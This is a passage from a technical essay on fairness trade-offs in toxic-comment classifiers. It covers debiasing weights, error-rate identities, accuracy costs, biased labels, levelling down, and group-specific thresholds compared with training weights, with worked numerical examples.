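A lower BNSP AUC suggests that the model misses more toxic comments that mention the group. Some of these comments mention the group while insulting someone else, but many attack the group itself, so the weights can increase the abuse that reaches the people they were meant to help. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease argue that protection from toxic content is a good that moderation distributes, so unequal FNRs may be a matter of distributive justice.

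Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested another debiasing method, which adds a penalty to the loss whenever swapping one identity word for another changes a comment's log-odds. With the penalty, the score of "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.14. The average difference in FPR between identity words fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but the average difference in FNR grew from 8.2 to 11.2. AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, so it did not reveal the wider gap in FNR.

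Garg and colleagues then read the toxic comments on which the two classifiers disagreed. The new classifier missed 83 that the old one had caught, and caught 20 that the old one had missed. Of the 83, 27 were toxic because of the particular identity word, as in "That's so gay". A classifier that ignores which group a comment names cannot recognise such abuse.

Some tests show no such decline in performance. Zhang and colleagues' weights slightly reduced misses on template sentences, and Borkan and colleagues found that the BNSP AUC stayed high on templates after Jigsaw had added harmless training text. But a toxic template contains an obvious insult, so a classifier can ignore the identity word and still detect the abuse. Real abuse is often less explicit, so the declines that Surana and Garg and colleagues measured on real comments are the better guide.

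The groups concerned may already have less protection than others. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they relied heavily on identity words. The services wrongly flagged harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people and missed coded hate against them. Perspective missed 21% of the toxic texts in a sample of Civil Comments, but 75% in a collection of mostly machine-written, implicit hate. Giving extra weight to harmless comments that contain "gay" does not help a classifier catch abuse that avoids the word, and it lowers the scores of abuse that uses it.

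Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, found a similar shortfall in human moderation. They used 16,221 Americans' judgements of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan to simulate which comments different teams of moderators would remove. Across four realistic mixes of moderators, removal reduced perceived toxicity by 9% to 11% for lesbian, gay and bisexual people and by 14% to 18% for everyone else. Black people got the smallest reduction of the four racial groups under every mix. The simulation did not include a classifier, but classifiers learn from human judgements like these.

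A strong argument for the weights is that wrongful removal silences the same people. Chen and Lee cite research in which both algorithms and users disproportionately flagged posts about experiences of racial discrimination, and seeing this weakened Black users' sense of belonging. Hartmann and colleagues found that moderation services often flag reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate). Removing these replies takes away one of the group's own defences against abuse. Users can also report abusive comments that the classifier missed, but a wrongly deleted comment is gone unless its author appeals.

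Which argument is stronger depends on how many misses the weight adds for each wrongful flag it removes. In the two-group example, a weight of 3 on harmless identity comments removed 60 wrongful flags and added 90 misses, or 1.5 misses for each flag removed. If the group bears both harms, it benefits only if a wrongful flag hurts its members more than 1.5 times as much as a missed toxic comment. The platform in that example estimated this ratio at 3, but members of the group may weigh the harms differently, and a platform should ask them before it sets the weight.

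### Checks before release

A developer should run these checks on the weighted and unweighted models, using the same held-out comments:

- Count wrongful flags and misses for each group at the threshold in use, and work out how many misses the weight adds per wrongful flag removed.
- Compare the BPSN AUC, BNSP AUC and subgroup AUC. If the subgroup AUC has not risen, expect any gain in BPSN AUC to come with a loss in BNSP AUC.
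- Count the harmless comments about each group that score above the level for automatic removal, and read them.
- Measure calibration for each group. To see how much of the error is chance, draw random labels that match the scores and measure it again.
- If moderators handle uncertain cases, measure each group's FPR and FNR on the comments that the system decides alone.
- Read the toxic comments that only the weighted model misses, ideally with members of the group. If a group has fewer than about 50 toxic test comments, collect more before drawing conclusions about missed abuse.

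## What equal false positive rates cost in accuracy

Groups with the same FPR and FNR usually differ in precision if their base rates differ. Equalising the FPRs also tends to increase total errors. Both effects follow from arithmetic, whatever the training method, but the number of extra errors is often small.

### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N cases with a base rate of p. The classifier correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) harmful cases and wrongly flags N(1 − p)FPR harmless ones. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also (1 − precision)/precision. Setting the two versions of this ratio equal and solving for the FPR gives

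FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white ones. With equal precision and equal FNRs, the FPR would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Their FNR was lower, which widened the gap.

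The same arithmetic applies to Civil Comments. The table uses the toxic shares from Vaidya and colleagues, with an assumed FPR of 3% and FNR of 40% in both groups.

| Per 1,000 comments | Black people mentioned | Christians mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 197 | 56 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 118 | 34 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 24 | 28 |
| Precision | 83% | 54% |

Nearly half of the flags on comments about Christians are mistakes, compared with about one in six on comments about Black people. With the higher toxic shares from *WILDS*, precision is 67% for comments about Christians and 90% for comments about Black people. The gap is much smaller between groups with similar toxic shares. With the shares for men and women in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, the same error rates would give a precision of 78% for comments about men and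 76% for comments about women.

A platform that wants 83% precision in both groups and keeps the FNR at 40% has to cut the FPR for comments about Christians to 0.7%. If two groups have equal precision and equal FNRs, the ratio of their FPRs equals the ratio of their values of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of a group's comments that are toxic. With the *WILDS* shares, that ratio is 4.4 for these two groups, and the *WILDS* models' FPRs differed by a factor of 3.8. An FPR gap of this size can therefore appear even when flags are about equally reliable in both groups.

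Letting the FNR vary is worse. A classifier with an FPR of 3% and a precision of 54% in both groups would have to miss 85% of the toxic comments about Black people. A precision of 83% in both groups is impossible at that FPR, because even a classifier that caught every toxic comment about Christians would have a precision of only 66% for that group. The FPR, precision and FNR can all be equal across groups only if the classifier never flags a harmless comment, which makes its FPR zero and its precision 100% in every group.

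A gap in FPR can cause harm even when precision is equal. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a high-risk rating the same extra penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between groups then equals the penalty multiplied by the difference in FPR. If a flag suspends a commenter for 24 hours, FPRs of 3% and 0.7% result in an average suspension of 43 minutes per harmless comment about Black people and 10 minutes per harmless comment about Christians.

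### Scores and the unfairness budget

A similar conflict exists for scores, before anyone chooses a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three goals at once only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. The goals are calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for harmful cases, and the same average score across groups for harmless cases.

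The proof is short. If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the group's base rate. Let m₁ be the average score of the group's toxic comments and m₀ that of its harmless ones. Then pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀ = p, which rearranges to

m₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m₁)

Suppose toxic comments score 0.6 on average in both groups. Harmless comments must then average 0.10 if they mention Black people and 0.02 if they mention Christians. The harmless averages match only if the same share of comments is toxic in both groups, or if toxic comments always score 1 and harmless ones always score 0.

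This theorem rules out perfect fairness on all three measures but gives no idea of how large the violations have to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for that, for two groups:

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × (s₁ − s₀)

Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among comments with the same label. Miscalibration is the gap between the shares of each group's comments that are toxic, among comments with the same score. Each gap gets more weight for labels or scores that are common and have both groups well represented. On the right-hand side, which Elzayn and Goldin call the total unfairness budget, MSE is the mean squared difference between the score and the label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless), s₁ is the share of toxic comments that belong to the first group, and s₀ is the share of harmless comments that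 belong to it. The identity requires scores to be calibrated over all comments together, though not within each group.

A version for yes-or-no decisions holds for any classifier. It scores each comment by the share of toxic comments among all those that received the same decision. Imbalance then means the gaps between groups in FPR and FNR, and miscalibration means the gaps in precision and in the share of unflagged comments that are toxic.

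In the Civil Comments example, with 1,000 comments per group, 78% of the toxic comments and 46% of the harmless ones mention Black people, a difference of 0.319 before rounding. The MSE is 0.067, so the budget is 0.067 × 0.319 = 0.021. Because the error rates are equal, the whole budget is miscalibration. The precision gap accounts for 0.006 and the unflagged comments for the other 0.015. Among the unflagged comments, 9.2% of those that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 2.4% of those that mention Christians.

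A better model that halved both error rates, to an FPR of 1.5% and an FNR of 20%, would reduce the budget to 0.012 and the precision gap from 29 to 17 percentage points. A classifier that flagged nothing would also have equal error rates across groups, but its budget would be 0.035. According to the identity, a fairness method that leaves the MSE unchanged can only trade one type of unfairness for another, and a method that raises the MSE adds to the total.

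Elzayn and Goldin checked this on COMPAS and three other standard data sets. As they gave their models more features, error and total unfairness fell together, close to the predicted line. When they applied methods from two open-source fairness toolkits to the COMPAS data, one type of unfairness tended to fall while another rose and the total increased.

The total is of limited use as a target because gaps in opposite directions cancel, so a small total can hide two large gaps. The weights in the sum also come from the statistics of the data, so they may not reflect the priorities of a platform that cares far more about wrongful flags than about the toxicity of unflagged comments. Elzayn and Goldin stress that their mathematical identity is descriptive and does not settle which type of unfairness is acceptable.

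### How many extra errors

The cost in accuracy depends on which decisions have to change. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out the best classifier under two fairness requirements, equal flag rates and equal true positive rates. Let h(x) be the probability that comment x is toxic and g(x) the probability that it belongs to the group. For equal flag rates, the best classifier flags the comment when

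h(x) > c + λ(g(x) − c̄)

Here c is the ordinary threshold, λ sets the strength of the correction, and c̄ is a constant that depends on the fairness measure. If c and c̄ are both 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6 for a comment that certainly belongs to the group, 0.4 for one that certainly does not, and 0.5 for one equally likely to belong or not. For equal true positive rates, the correction multiplies h(x) instead of adding to the threshold. Yang and colleagues' rule, described earlier, covers equal false positive rates.

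Menon and Williamson derive a simple method from their rule. A developer trains one model to predict toxicity and another to predict the group, then combines their outputs. The developer can change λ without retraining either model. On German credit data, with age over 25 as the group trait, the method was generally competitive with an earlier one that built the constraint into training.

Each decision changed to equalise false positive rates adds expected errors. At a threshold of 0.5, leaving up a comment that is 55% likely to be toxic adds 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 expected errors, so 100 such changes add ten. Leaving up 100 comments that are 95% likely to be toxic adds 90. Menon and Williamson prove that the total loss is the average of |h(x) − c| over all comments, where h(x) is the probability that comment x is toxic, c is the threshold, and comments whose decision doesn't change are counted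 as zero.

How many decisions have to change depends on how closely the target and the group trait are related. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with cases spread evenly between −1 and 1. A case is positive if it lies above 0 and belongs to the group if it lies above t. At t = 0, the group consists of exactly the positive cases, and requiring equal flag rates raises the lowest possible error rate from zero to 50%. At t = 0.5, it raises it to 17%. If the features that predict the target carried no information about the group, the fairness requirement would not raise the error rate.

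Equal false positive rates are less demanding than equal flag rates. A perfect classifier flags no negative cases in either group, so it meets the requirement without losing accuracy. The requirement reduces accuracy only when the classifier is uncertain and the groups differ, for example in their base rates.

A simple model shows how much accuracy a toxic comment classifier might lose by equalising false positive rates. Suppose one number captures everything the classifier can learn from a comment, apart from the group it mentions. In both groups, this number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless comments and on 2 for toxic ones, which gives an AUC of 0.92 within each group. The table assumes 10,000 comments per group, with the same base rates as before, and shows the fewest possible errors at each FPR gap.

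| | No constraint | Half the FPR gap | Equal FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, Black people mentioned | 4.4% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| FPR, Christians mentioned | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| FNR, Black people mentioned | 38% | 44% | 49% |
| FNR, Christians mentioned | 66% | 59% | 49% |
| Errors in 20,000 comments | 1,555 | 1,581 | 1,661 |

Equalising FPRs lowers accuracy only from 92.2% to 91.7%. Closing the first half of the FPR gap adds 26 errors, and closing the second half adds 80. Zeng and colleagues proved more generally that, for measures such as the difference in FPR, each further reduction lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. A platform that can accept a small gap can therefore avoid most of the lost accuracy.

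Equal FPRs also add fewer errors when the classifier is better. If the centres of the two curves were three standard deviations apart instead of two, giving an AUC of 0.98, equal FPRs would add about 50 errors instead of 106.

The average change is small, but the changes within each group are larger. Wrongful flags on comments about Black people fall from 356 to 198, but missed toxic comments about them rise from 755 to 958. For comments about Christians, wrongful flags rise from 75 to 233 and misses fall from 370 to 272. In the model, toxicity is equally easy to recognise in both groups. Surana's subgroup AUCs show that this is not true of all groups in Civil Comments, so the actual loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller.

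### Estimating the best attainable trade-off

A developer who plots accuracy against fairness for one training method cannot tell whether a steep curve reflects the data or a poor method. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest error that any classifier could achieve at each level of unfairness. Its method needs only each case's group and soft label (the probability that the case is positive).

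Without a fairness requirement, the best classifier always picks the more likely label, so a case with soft label c adds min(c, 1 − c) to the expected number of errors. Three comments with soft labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 add 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so the lowest possible error rate is 0.6/3, or 20%.

A fairness requirement changes the thresholds, so the method must estimate them too. It splits the soft labels into two sets and uses the first to estimate the size of each group and calculate the group thresholds for a given correction λ. When the requirement is equal flag rates, the thresholds are 1/2 + λ/(2π) for the group with more flags and 1/2 − λ/(2π′) for the other, where π and π′ are the groups' shares of the data. With two equally large groups and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. The method then applies them to the second set to estimate the error rate and the remaining gap. It repeats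 this for other values of λ, chosen by bisection, to approach the desired gap.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on photographs that many people had labelled (CIFAR-10H), and on US census records (Adult). For the census records, the soft labels were the predictions of a logistic regression. They compared the method's estimate of the minimum error with the results of four other methods, including the reductions method. Averaged over five runs, the error of three of these methods was above the estimated minimum at the same level of unfairness. The error of the fourth, MIFPO, was often below it, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to MIFPO optimising a different lower bound. Some methods had error above the minimum even when the fairness requirement was too loose to matter, so part of the error that seemed to come from the requirement was ordinary training error.

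So far the method covers equal flag rates and equal true positive rates. Swapping the labels would adapt the true positive version to false positive rates. Rare groups need far more data. In the part of the guarantee that depends on λ, the number of labels needed to estimate a group's threshold grows with the inverse fourth power of the group's share of the data. At the same λ, a group that makes up 10% of the data could need 625 times as many labels as a group that makes up half.

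The method can be applied to Civil Comments because each comment's toxicity value is the fraction of raters who called it toxic. But with ten raters this soft label is noisy, and the noise makes the task look easier than it is. A comment that would split raters evenly in the long run should add 0.5 to the expected errors. With ten raters, the observed split is usually uneven, so such a comment adds only 0.38 on average. The method would also measure error against a randomly chosen rater's opinion, while toxicity classifiers usually have to match the majority.

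### Studies that found almost no cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that selection for programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety could be made substantially fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. Each programme could help only a limited number of people and used a model to choose them. The team adjusted the selection for each group after training, so that the programme reached a similar share of the people in need in every group.

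Menon and Williamson's formula suggests why. With a fixed number of places, an adjustment replaces people just above the cutoff in one group with people just below it in another. If their probabilities of need are similar, each replacement reduces accuracy only slightly. The result therefore requires enough borderline cases in each group and a model that ranks them about equally well. It also applies to equal true positive rates when selection is a benefit. A platform that wants equal FPRs when a flag is a penalty has to check its own data, although the half-point loss in the model above is similarly small.

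Approximate fairness is also easier to achieve than the impossibility theorems might suggest. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that a model, especially an accurate one, can meet several conflicting fairness criteria at once if small violations are allowed.

### When the labels are biased

All these drops in accuracy are measured against the labels in the data. Borkan and colleagues note that their bias measures assume reliable labels, which are not available in every use. If the labels are less accurate for one group, a drop in measured accuracy may be an improvement.

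Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments about a group are toxic, but raters also mark 90 of the harmless ones as toxic. A classifier that always agrees with the raters has a measured accuracy of 100%, but its true accuracy is 91% because it repeats their 90 mistakes. Replacing it with a classifier that labels every comment correctly would raise true accuracy to 100% but lower measured accuracy to 91%.

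Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) made this argument in *Unlocking Fairness*. According to the summary in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025), they simulated fair labels for the test data and found that fairness and accuracy then rose together. A researcher knows the fair labels in a simulation, but a platform would need other evidence of them, such as a second round of rating by people who know the group's language.

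Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can sometimes recover the most accurate classifier from biased data alone. They require equal true positive rates and study bias that removes or relabels positive examples from a disadvantaged group. The equivalent for toxicity, with positives and negatives swapped, is to require equal false positive rates when the data lack harmless comments about a group.

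Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 mildly worded comments are harmless, whichever group they mention, but that the data are missing 95% of the harmless ones about one group. For every 1,000 mildly worded comments about that group, 45 harmless and 100 toxic ones remain, so an ordinary classifier would flag them all. If false positive rates have to be equal, a classifier can flag them only by also flagging mildly worded background comments, where harmless ones outnumber toxic ones nine to one. If the background is large enough, the classifier with the fewest errors under this constraint flags neither set, which is also right for the complete data.

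The proof relies on two strong conditions. The groups must have the same base rate and be equally easy to classify in the unbiased data, and the bias must affect examples with a given label at random, so that the remaining ones are still typical. The shortage of harmless comments containing "gay" in the Wikipedia data resembles this kind of bias. Raters' misjudgments of reclaimed slurs or a particular dialect are different because they depend on the wording. The misjudged comments count as toxic in the data, so flagging them does not raise the measured FPR. In the example with 90 mislabelled comments, the classifier that agrees with the raters has a measured FPR of zero but a true FPR of 10%, and equalising measured FPRs would not correct this.

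Leininger and colleagues describe a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which traits such as race have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. Base rates in that world are equal across groups, so a model can have both equal error rates and equal precision. They used two existing methods to transform real-world data to approximate this world. In simulations and on US mortgage data, models trained on the transformed data satisfied several fairness criteria without losing accuracy.

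Accuracy there means agreement with the transformed labels, so the result depends on how good the transformation is. It also depends on a normative judgement that differences in base rates result entirely from discrimination and biased data collection. That judgement deserves serious consideration in mortgage lending, where past discrimination may have affected applicants' finances. It fits toxic comments poorly when the groups are defined by whom a comment mentions, for the same reason that Kamiran and Calders' weights can make a classifier miss real abuse.

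### Making some worse off and none better

A classifier can also reach parity by treating one group worse, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that many fairness methods equalise performance by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served one.

Equalised odds can make a classifier less accurate for one group without making it more accurate for another. Suppose that at a false positive rate (FPR) of 3%, the best available classifier misses 20% of the toxic comments about one group and 40% of those about another, because abuse of the second group is more often coded. The only way to equalise the false negative rates without raising the FPR is to let through abuse of the first group that the classifier could have caught. If there are 100 toxic comments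 about each group, the classifier then misses 20 more about the first and still misses 40 about the second.

A developer can always equalise FPRs without levelling down, by raising the threshold for the group with the higher rate. But a method that minimises total errors will usually raise the lower rate as well as reduce the higher one. In the model above, this tripled the wrongful flags on comments about Christians, but it also caught 97 more toxic comments about them. A platform that considers wrongful flags the greater harm would still see the change as a loss.

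Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards for each group instead of equality between groups. For false positives, this means capping every group's FPR. With a cap of 2.5%, the model makes 1,601 errors instead of 1,661. Comments about Black people get the same protection from wrongful flags as under equal FPRs, and comments about Christians keep their FPR of 0.8%. The FPR for comments about Black people is still about three times as high as for comments about Christians, so the cap won't satisfy anyone who objects to unequal treatment as such.

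One defence of strict parity is that it encourages developers to improve their classifiers. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed equalised odds, argues that this criterion shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can respond by improving the classifier. Under a cap, a developer has no reason to improve a group's results once they meet the standard. The defence of parity works only if the classifier can be improved and the developer bears the consequences of errors, but on a platform, users bear much of the harm from missed abuse.

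Another reply is that some harms are comparative. Comments compete for readers, so people who write about one group lose influence if the platform removes their harmless comments three times as often as other people's, even if both rates are low. Reducing other people's advantage therefore helps them somewhat. This argument is more persuasive for ranking and visibility than for wrongful account bans, which are just as bad for the person banned however many others are banned.

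Philosophers have debated the same objection to equality in general. Derek Parfit asked whether it would be better in any way if the sighted lost their sight so that nobody could see more than the blind. Larry Temkin answered that it would be better in one respect, equality, but much worse overall. In his view, parity has some value, but it has to be weighed against the harm of achieving it.

For wrongful flags, a cap is usually the better starting point because it limits the harm to the worst-affected group without requiring more errors elsewhere. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not rule out levelling down in every case, but they find that researchers rarely report the measurements needed to justify it. Readers cannot tell from the size of the gap before and after an intervention whether one group gained or another lost.

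## Weights compared with group-specific thresholds

A developer can also leave the loss unweighted, train the most accurate classifier possible, and then give each group its own threshold. The evidence favours this simpler method for tabular data if the system is allowed to use group labels when it makes decisions. The evidence is less certain for text classifiers.

### How group thresholds work

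Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalised odds, also worked out how to choose the thresholds. To equalise FPRs, the developer sorts each group's harmless held-out comments by score and sets a threshold that flags the same share in every group. If a group has 1,000 harmless comments and the target is 2%, its threshold goes between the 20th and 21st highest scores. The model does not change, and the system needs only the score and group of each new comment.

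If many comments share a score, there may be no threshold that gives exactly the target FPR. In the two-group example, no weight made the FPRs equal, but group-specific thresholds can if the system decides some comments at random. To match the background's FPR of 2.3%, the system flags all identity comments scored 0.9 and a random 12% of those scored 0.6.

Equalised odds is harder to achieve, because one threshold per group has to make both the FPR and the FNR equal across groups. Moving a group's threshold traces its ROC curve, which plots the share of toxic comments caught against the FPR. Two groups' curves may meet only at the ends, where the classifier flags nothing or everything. Hardt and colleagues solve this by switching at random between two thresholds, which lets a group reach points below its own curve. At any given FPR, the share of toxic comments caught in every group is then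 limited to what the classifier can catch in the group where it performs worst.

| | No constraint | Equal FPRs | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, identity mentioned | 9.4% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| FPR, background | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| FNR, identity mentioned | 29% | 60% | 64% |
| FNR, background | 47% | 47% | 64% |
| Errors in 2,000 comments | 197 | 224 | 231 |

The last column shows the equalised odds solution with the fewest errors. The system flags all comments scored 0.9 and a random 57% of the background comments scored 0.6. It makes only seven more errors than under equal FPRs. The FPR falls from 2.3% to 1.3% in both groups, but the system misses more of the abuse in both.

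### Why an ideal model gives the same decisions

Cruz and Hardt (2023) prove in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that if scores are calibrated within every group, the threshold w / (1 + w) derived earlier minimises the weighted loss for all of them. If w is the same for every group, only a fairness requirement can justify different thresholds.

Any group threshold t corresponds to a weight of t / (1 − t) on the group's harmless comments. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, equal FPRs of 2.5% gave the fewest errors, with thresholds of 0.63 for comments that mention Black people and 0.29 for those that mention Christians. An ideal model trained with weights of 1.7 and 0.41 on the two groups' harmless comments would produce the same decisions with a threshold of 0.5 for both groups.

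Weights cannot do better than thresholds in the ideal case where the scores are the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues proved that, in that case, the best classifier that satisfies equalised odds needs only the score and the group. Two comments from the same group with the same probability of being toxic have the same expected effect on error rates, so the classifier gains nothing by also using their wording. The proof also covers equal FPRs.

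### Where the methods part

Group-specific thresholds require the group label of every new case, but weights require group labels only for the training data. Using thresholds also requires a rule for comments that mention several groups. If a label is missing, the developer can estimate the probability that the case belongs to each group and adjust its threshold accordingly, as in Menon and Williamson's method, but this adds another model with its own errors.

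The effectiveness of group-specific thresholds also depends on how well the model ranks cases within each group. Miscalibration alone does little harm, because the developer can choose the thresholds using held-out data. Surana's tests showed that the main obstacle is overlap between the scores of positive and negative cases in the same group.

Hardt and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much imperfect scores can add to a fair classifier's loss. For each group and label, they compare the share of cases above a threshold under the model's scores with the share under the true probabilities. If the largest difference at any threshold is d, the fair classifier's expected loss is at most 2√2 × d above the best possible. That is at most 5.7 extra errors per 100 cases when d = 0.02 and 28 when d = 0.10, so the guarantee is of little use for a poor model.

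Thresholds are also easier to change, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that suddenly has fewer beds and has to change how many patients it selects.

### When thresholds do no better than chance

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which correcting a finished model fails completely. In a version about detecting toxic comments, half the comments are toxic. Whether a comment mentions a certain group matches its label 95% of the time, and whether it uses hostile wording matches 90% of the time. Apart from their link to the label, the two signals are unrelated.

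A classifier trained only to minimise the number of mistakes flags every comment that mentions the group and ignores the wording. If the developer keeps only its yes-or-no decisions, they cannot distinguish between comments within a group. They can then equalise the error rates only by treating both groups identically, which gives an error rate of 50%. A classifier trained with the fairness requirement would use the wording instead, and would equalise the error rates with only 10% errors.

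Log loss avoids this failure because its scores preserve both signals:

| | Hostile wording | Mild wording |
|---|---|---|
| Group mentioned | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Group not mentioned | 0.32 | 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.8 for comments that mention the group and 0.2 for the rest flags all the hostile comments and no others. To apply these thresholds, the developer needs to keep the scores, not just the decisions.

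The second counterexample is more worrying because the model cannot produce good scores. Woodworth and colleagues restrict a linear model so tightly that it relies on a single feature. That feature is the group, because it is the better predictor, so every comment in a group gets the same score. Thresholds again do no better than chance, even though the model was trained with squared loss, which normally produces probabilities. A real toxicity classifier is far less restricted, but a small model with few features could have a milder form of the problem.

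### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such failures occur on real data, using six data sets that each cover between 49,000 and 2.3 million people. Five come from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, and involve predicting income, commuting time, public health insurance, changes of address and employment. The sixth involves predicting heavy use of medical services. They ran the five census tasks once with four racial groups and once with two, which makes 11 evaluation tasks in all.

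Cruz and Hardt compared 20 methods on each task, training each method 50 times per task with different settings, for a total of 11,000 models. Four of the methods were ordinary models (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression). The other 16 paired one of these with a fairness method that changes the data or the training. Seven of the pairings used the reductions method or its grid search, both of which train with group weights, so the study is a direct test of weights against thresholds.

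Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons often put thresholds at a disadvantage. Researchers required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods a small gap, and they applied the methods to models of different quality. To correct the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. Such comparisons may also explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that the reductions method matched or beat thresholds.

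Their solution to the second problem, "unprocessing", is to take a model trained for fairness and choose new group thresholds that maximise accuracy, with no fairness requirement. Suppose model A is 80% accurate with a gap of 20 percentage points between groups, and model B is 78% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is clearly better. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 79%, A probably has the better scores, and choosing thresholds for A that reduce its gap to 5 points should leave it more accurate than B.

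For each task, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data. They then set group-specific thresholds on it for a range of permitted gaps between groups and compared the results with all 1,000 models on test data. On all 11 tasks, this model with group-specific thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within the 95% confidence intervals.

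With four racial groups, training with a fairness method produced the most accurate model after unprocessing on three of the five census tasks, and ordinary training did on the other two. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes produce better scores because they use more computation. The reductions method and its grid search took ten to a hundred times as long to train as the ordinary boosted trees, while finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

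Cruz and Hardt study only tabular data, on which boosted trees probably come close to the true probabilities, and leave text and images to future work. Their result is therefore strong evidence for a bank or a welfare office, but only indirect evidence for a platform that fine-tunes a language model. On the smallest data set, the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a modest advantage for another method.

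### What the 2026 studies add

Thresholds can also widen the gap between groups if the developer chooses them carelessly. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard threshold tool to 21 combinations of model and task across eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending and education. When set to equalise flag rates, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points, though four cases are too few to establish a rule.

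The five failures among the large gaps were mostly problems of measurement. Four disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. One of the test sets included a single Native American defendant, whose result alone could determine the largest gap. In the fifth case, a random forest had almost memorised the training data that Narla used to choose the thresholds, and its gap grew from 24 to 36 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on held-out data instead, the gap fell to less than 1 point.

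Narla's figures for equalised odds are more relevant to false positives. The largest gap in error rates narrowed in 15 of the 21 cases and widened in six, three of them random forests. These tests show how to use thresholds, but none compared thresholds with weights, so they don't show which to prefer.

Narla also found a case in which thresholds improved the ratio between groups but treated borrowers worse. A model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the borrowers with the lowest incomes as for those with the highest. Thresholds brought the ratio to about 1, but they did so by raising the share of predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% at every income level. Much of the increase probably came from setting the tool to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal importance. Minimising the cost-weighted error would be a better setting for a developer worried about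 false positives.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give a theoretical reason to expect thresholds to do well. They studied the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules that can't be made fairer without becoming less useful, or more useful without becoming less fair. For any fairness measure based on a single average outcome per group, including the FPR, they prove that every rule on the frontier applies group thresholds to the true probabilities. If a rule flags some comments but leaves up others from the same group that are more likely to be toxic, swapping those decisions can reduce errors without changing the group's FPR. The theorem does not cover equalised odds, which involves two measures at once.

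Wilms and Heitz then compared group-specific thresholds with a method that builds fairness into training, using census data to predict who has a high income. Thresholds gave higher accuracy at the same gap in flag rates. But the other method was less accurate even with no fairness requirement, so part of the difference came from poorer training. They also picked the best of 10,000 threshold pairs on the test data, which slightly favours thresholds.

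The trained-in method achieved fairness by learning a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other, both somewhat blurred. It did not have the group label, so it had presumably inferred the group from related features. Removing the label from a model's inputs therefore does not guarantee that the model treats groups alike.

Combining the two methods seems to bring little benefit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, trained models with a fairness method until the gap fell below a set level, then adjusted the outputs to narrow it further. On Brazilian exam data and US income data, the combination was slightly better in some cases, but its results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone. These tasks had four or more classes, so the result may not apply exactly to a two-class classifier.

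### What the law allows

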